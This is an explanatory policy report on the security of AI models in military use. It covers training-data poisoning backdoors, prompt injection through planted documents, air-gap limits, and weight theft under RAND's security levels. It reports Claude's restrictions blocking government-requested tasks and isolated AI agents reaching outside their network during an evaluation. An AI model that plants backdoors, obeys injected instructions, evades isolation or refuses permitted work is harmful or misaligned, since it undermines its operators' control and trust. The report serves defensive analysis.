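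The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger. A rise of 50 on their scale meant visibly damaged text, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200.

In fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, the attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The backdoor made the model Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This result matters for the "military-tuned" models that the department has begun to use, because fine-tuning gives an adversary another set of data to poison. Souly and colleagues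 note that such data often comes from outside contractors, which an adversary could infiltrate.

The study does not show that 250 documents would put a working backdoor into a deployed frontier model. Frontier models have many more than 13 billion weights and go through extensive safety training after they learn from raw text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive that training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

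Gibberish is also easy to teach a model and easy to notice. An adversary would want something subtler, such as slightly milder assessments of one country's forces, and nobody knows whether that would take 250 documents or many thousands. The documents would also have to get past the model maker's filters. Getting text into public sources is probably not the main obstacle, since Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text.

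Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Even close guesses may not help, since the models in the fine-tuning experiments usually behaved normally when given a phrase similar to the trigger. If the trigger were three words from a vocabulary of 20,000, there would be eight trillion possible combinations.

The alternatives are to filter the training data or to search the finished model for signs of a trigger. Filtering can fail. Souly and colleagues describe a 2025 method that taught a model specific responses that never appeared in its training text. They list backdoor detection as a subject for further research, and researchers have not established how often detection would find an unknown backdoor in a frontier model. The military is in a weaker position than the model's maker because it usually receives the finished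 model without its training data.

### Are purpose-built models safer?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that commercial models pose a much greater safety and security threat than models built for military purposes. She made the argument after the department awarded contracts for four commercial models faster than testing and risk assessment normally allow. She added that the department had recently halved its operational testing office.

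Khlaaf's example was Grok, which in 2025 praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". She attributed this to a change that Grok's maker, xAI, had made to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. She said a model "can always be nudged and tampered" with by its maker or an adversary, which gives them too much control over military systems.

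The risk of poisoning strengthens her case, because commercial models learn from public websites that anyone can write for, while a military could choose every document that goes into its own model. But if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, choosing documents carefully helps only if it keeps nearly all the poisoned ones out. A military that fine-tunes a published commercial model also inherits any poisoning from the original training data.

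Supporters of commercial models can reply that companies with many customers can afford far more testing against attack. The competition results partly support this, since Claude and GPT models resisted prompt injection better than most of the models with published weights, the kind a military could most easily adapt for itself. A purpose-built model would also need to match commercial ones in accuracy, which is difficult for broad analysis but more realistic for a narrow job such as extracting ship names from port records. Khlaaf's argument is therefore strongest for narrow tasks, where a small model and a controlled set of documents may be enough.

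### The maker as a source of tampering

The US government has argued in court that a model's maker can be a security risk. In March 2026, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to permit all lawful uses of Claude. A memorandum by Emil Michael cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At a hearing in May, the government said the software could contain "red line" restrictions that officials did not know about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

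Anthropic replied that it has no kill switch and cannot see or control its models after the Pentagon deploys them. It also said the Pentagon can test each model first, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Its lawyer told the court that the company could not change its tools without the military's permission and did not want to second-guess operational decisions.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In response to the kill-switch argument, the court said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems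 that remain trapped in amber". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it more than once from doing tasks that government users requested.

The court did not find that Anthropic had secretly sabotaged anything. It said it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" and held that the law does not require a bad motive. CCIA, an industry association that supported Anthropic in the case, criticizes this reading in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for treating open contract terms like hostile interference. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on similar grounds, arguing that the law covers deceptive and subversive acts.

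The legal outcome could still change. In August, a California court found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree.

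Whichever side wins, the technical point in the ruling applies to every supplier. OpenAI, Google and xAI also train new versions, and an employee working for a foreign government could misuse the access that engineers have. The pre-deployment testing that Anthropic offers is a good way to find open restrictions, because a tester can ask the model to do the military's tasks and record what it refuses, but it would probably miss a deliberate backdoor. The department's goal of fielding new models within 30 days also means more versions to check and less time for each.

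### What an air gap does and does not block

An air gap helps protect a model against manipulation. Participants in the 2026 competition could read a model's replies and revise their attacks, but an outsider attacking an isolated network sees no replies. If hidden text makes a model try to send a secret file to an outside address, the network has no route to that address. The gap also restricts the model's maker. Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reports Anthropic's statement that it cannot manipulate Claude on classified networks.

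However, many of the models on classified networks have public versions, and an adversary can try thousands of hidden texts on those before planting the best ones. It does not need to know which model the military uses, because attacks that work on one model often work on others. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models in their tests. The attacks worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. Military fine-tuning or a different platform could make these attacks less reliable, but the public evidence does not show by how much.

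An intelligence network also has to take in outside documents, including some written by adversaries. An air gap controls how those documents enter, but the filters along the way look mainly for malicious software and can miss instructions to a language model, which are ordinary text. If a model reads 200 planted documents and each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success is about 63 percent. The attacker would need to plant more than 200, because the military would never collect some of the documents and the search software would never retrieve others.

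Poisoning happens before the model reaches the classified network. A backdoor learned in training is part of the weights, so it arrives with an approved delivery, and a check for tampering in transit would not detect it. The attacker does not need a connection to the network to activate the backdoor later, because the trigger can arrive in a collected document.

Isolation can also delay repairs. DevX's *Anthropic Says Pentagon-Deployed AI Immutable* points out that the barriers that keep intruders out also limit a supplier's ability to fix faults after deployment. A weakness that the maker has already fixed in its public model may remain on the classified network until the next approved update. Operators also need to test whether software inside an isolated network can reach outside it, because supposedly isolated AI agents did so during an evaluation in July 2026.

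The most useful additional protection is to separate reading from acting, so that a model that summarizes foreign documents cannot also change files, send messages or update a target list. Operators can measure the remaining risk by placing harmless hidden instructions in incoming documents and counting how many change a summary without an analyst noticing.

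## Could the weights, and any secrets trained into them, be stolen?

Theft is harder to notice than prompt injection or data poisoning, because the owner's copy of the model keeps working normally. The most capable states could probably steal the weights of a leading American model today, and the company that made it is probably an easier target than the military network. Secrets trained into a military version would be harder for a foreign spy to reach, but another user of the same network might get them by asking the model.

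### What a thief would gain

Someone who steals a model's weights gets its abilities without paying to develop them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words, approximately. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

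Those abilities now include hacking. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, which tests whether an AI agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities without help. Anyone who stole a copy could use it to hack with no company watching for misuse.

The thief could also use the copy to prepare attacks on the military's own system. With the exact weights, an adversary could test millions of variations of a hidden instruction offline and inspect the model's internal calculations to see why each one failed. An adversary that practised on a public model could not be sure that its instructions would also work on the classified version.

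### Training on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning to have AI companies train military versions of their models on classified information, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. In April, Fortune (2026) wrote that the Pentagon was discussing the training and that the report had drawn immediate criticism.

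Secrets are harder to restrict to authorized users when a model is trained on them than when it retrieves them. A platform that retrieves documents for a model can withhold any that the user is not permitted to see. But training spreads the information across the weights, and every user queries the same weights. Language models memorize some of their training text, especially passages that occur many times, and can use facts from it without repeating the wording. No filter can reliably trace a sentence in a reply to the secret report it came from.

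Intelligence agencies give people access to secrets only when their work requires it. If every analyst's AI assistant has learned all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window", Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told Fortune. He gave the example of an analyst working on Iraq, who should not see reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. Raymond now runs an AI infrastructure company with government clients, so he has a commercial interest in how agencies handle their data, but the problem he describes is real.

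The department could train a separate model for each compartment, but that would cost more and lose much of the benefit of combining the data. Training a model to refuse certain questions would help against casual curiosity but less against a determined insider, since attackers have repeatedly found wording that gets past such training. The safer choice is to leave the most sensitive reports out of training and supply them by retrieval.

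If the department trains a model on secrets, it should guard the weights as closely as the most sensitive document in the training data. Nobody has published a measurement of how much training data a thief could recover from a military model's weights.

### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* is the standard public work on preventing the theft of model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts (31, according to its conclusion), including six government information-security specialists and 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies. It also searched for real cases of each attack method. It included a method if it found a case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method likely, or if several vouched for cases that were not public.

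The result was a list of 38 attack vectors in nine categories:

- running unauthorized code
- compromising passwords and other credentials
- undermining the access-control system
- bypassing the main security system, for example through a forgotten copy
- attacks specific to AI
- reaching isolated networks, reading leaked signals and wiretapping
- physical access, from a planted USB device to a military takeover
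- supply-chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or getting a spy hired

RAND also defined five classes of attacker and a security level to stop each. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor sign-in, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights stored only on servers, outside penetration tests |
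| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Completely isolated storage, eight independent layers |

The experts rated how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated eight vectors as likely infeasible for the three weaker classes but likely feasible for one or both of the state-level classes, so a company that prepares only for criminals could overlook all eight. The ratings are rough averages of opinion, and they mostly describe an attack on an ordinary technology company with SL1 security. They indicate which methods each class can use, but they don't measure the chance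 of a successful theft from a classified data centre.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would be enough, and an organization can't prove that it has reached SL5 by completing its list of measures.

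RAND's levels also cover only theft, copying and imitation of the weights. They exclude data poisoning, and they include prompt injection only when it makes a system run an attacker's code. A company could meet every SL5 requirement and still deliver a poisoned model to the military.

### Where the companies stand in 2026

In 2024 RAND concluded that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to get there. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, estimates that frontier companies are at roughly SL3. The estimate comes from outside the companies and is not based on an audit, and security probably differs between them. If it is right, their defences should stop most criminals and disgruntled employees, but not a capable intelligence service.

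Work on SL5 is still at the planning stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is the first revision of a standard. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing, which companies have to plan years ahead. The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the standard, lists 43 controls and aims for security against nation-states by 2028 or 2029. It wants AI companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to. More than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, are contributing, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

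The companies accept that weights need protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security as a common element in the policies of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and xAI. But these policies are commitments and don't show what level of security each company has reached.

The public record contains leaks and break-ins but no confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights by a foreign state. RAND counts one certain leak of a top model, and arguably a second, citing reports about Meta and Mistral. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two other reported breaches. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic began a limited release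 of the model. Using a model is different from taking its weights, but RAND also lists contractors' access as one way weights could be stolen.

The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

### Is classified hosting enough?

A classified data centre has advantages over a company's ordinary one: cleared staff, guarded buildings and no direct route to the internet. These meet several of RAND's upper-level requirements, but far from all of them. Compliance with FedRAMP High, the baseline from which Secret-level cloud accreditation starts, is one of about 40 measures that RAND adds at SL4. Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, the category for closely held intelligence, is one of 17 that it adds at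 SL5.

Some of the other additions are specific to weights. For example, SL4 calls for simple, specialized hardware at every connection and for confidential computing, in which the processor keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected area. The accreditation rules set a file's protection by its sensitivity and do not specifically require either measure. A classified site could have both, but its accreditation certificate would not show whether it does.

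RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among its attack vectors. It cites a study that found that, over 15 years, 17 families of malware used USB devices to cross air gaps, all with suspected links to states. In 2008, one such program infected Defense Department computers after someone found a USB device in a car park at a Middle Eastern base. One expert told RAND that automated tests on classified networks detected unintended communication with the internet about 300 times a year. This is only one person's figure, and an unintended connection is not a theft, but it shows that isolation needs constant checking.

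An air gap does not stop someone who already works behind it, and the experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Both the NSA and the CIA have lost hacking tools, even though protecting secrets is central to their work. Security clearances reduce the risk, but each additional site adds administrators who might be bribed or deceived.

Guarding the classified copy perfectly would not protect the company's own copy. The company trains the model on its own computers and usually still serves it to the public from an internet-connected data centre. A foreign intelligence service that wants the model's general abilities would have little reason to attack the Secret network when it could try to steal the weights from a company with SL3 security. If it did break into the Secret network, it would probably want the documents more than the weights.

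Classified hosting protects military secrets trained into a model better than it protects the underlying model, because the company has a copy of the underlying model but should have none of the version trained on secrets. This holds only if the training also happens on the classified network and nobody takes the resulting weights back to the company.

### Slowing a copy down

The size of frontier weights helps defenders, because the weights can fill a terabyte or more while a model's replies are short. Sending one terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but about 93 days at one megabit a second. RAND therefore recommends hardware limits on outgoing data at SL4 and suggests, as an example, that no more than 5 percent of the weights' size should be able to leave in a year.

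A thief may not need the whole terabyte. Models still work fairly well when each weight is stored in four bits, which cuts a 16-bit model to a quarter of its size. RAND adds that in some designs, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. Together, these reductions would shrink the file to one-sixteenth of its original size.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full terabyte | One-sixteenth |
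|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 6 days |
| 5 percent of a terabyte a year | 20 years | 15 months |

RAND advises planners to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the full file. Even then, the strictest limit in the table helps a great deal, because stealing the model would take 15 months and it would be out of date by then.

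The experts argued heatedly about the drawbacks of such limits. Five percent of a terabyte a year is 50 gigabytes, or about 76,000 uncompressed 300-word replies a day. That is plenty for a command's intelligence staff but could be too little for a service with a million users. The limits wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, which can hold a terabyte, so RAND would ban phones, laptops and storage devices from the area around the machines. The military also needs an approved way to bring in new models, possibly every month, and has to keep anyone from using it to take weights out.

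### Published weights, imitation and know-how

Some companies publish their models' weights. RAND excludes these models from its report because securing one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. A military that uses one cannot keep the base model from an adversary, and should assume that the adversary is already practising attacks on it. In return, the military can choose a model without relying on the maker's security.

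The concern is then the secrecy of whatever the military adds to the model. Some fine-tuning methods store their changes in a separate file that may be only 1 percent of the model's size. For a one-terabyte model, a thief could copy that 10-gigabyte file over a one-megabit-per-second connection in about 22 hours. If the fine-tuning used classified data, the file could be the most sensitive part of the system and the hardest to protect with output limits.

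An adversary can also imitate a closed model without taking its weights. This is called distillation, and it involves asking the model many questions and training another model on the replies. An air gap keeps outsiders from doing this to the classified copy but not to the public version. A bipartisan bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance against distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). A distilled model only behaves similarly to the original, so it is less useful than the real weights for preparing attacks. Distilling the public version also would not reveal secrets trained only into the military version.

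The techniques that make models better are even harder to protect than the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these techniques, identifying 44 attack vectors and defining five further security levels. Weights sit in a few large files, but a valuable technique may be short enough to explain in a conversation, and it also exists in code, messages and the memories of many employees. The experts consulted for the paper considered human intelligence threats highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

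Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose, as the main defence, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the top two levels, this could mean shielded offices, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel, all of which would slow research. Classified hosting does almost nothing to protect this knowledge, because the researchers who have it work at the company.

### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

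Companies have commercial reasons to protect their models, but they bear only part of the harm from a theft. Nevo adds in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that competition discourages any one company from accepting costly security on its own. A large customer such as the Pentagon could change that by making security a condition of its contracts.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed a step in this direction, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. It would apply to companies with Defense Department AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. These companies would have to:

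- report the theft of weights and other national security incidents within 72 hours of discovery
- report material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that they are material
- tell the department who has access to the weights and what protects them
- certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete

The department would have 180 days after enactment to write the regulations. It has not published prices for the May 2026 agreements, so outsiders cannot tell which of the eight suppliers would qualify.

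The bill was still a proposal on October 8, 2026, when Vincent described it. Gillibrand had introduced a broader bill on June 2, which went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. It already contained the 72-hour and seven-day deadlines and limits on autonomous weapons, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June amendment to the annual defence bill in the House, offered a weaker alternative. It provides for voluntary guidance on insider threats and states that contractors need not adopt any of it.

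If a company promptly reported that an adversary had its model's weights, commanders who relied on that model could switch to another or stop giving it untrusted documents. But the 72-hour deadline starts only when the company discovers the theft, and RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undetected for years. The bill's security guidance would also be voluntary, so a company could comply fully and remain at SL3.
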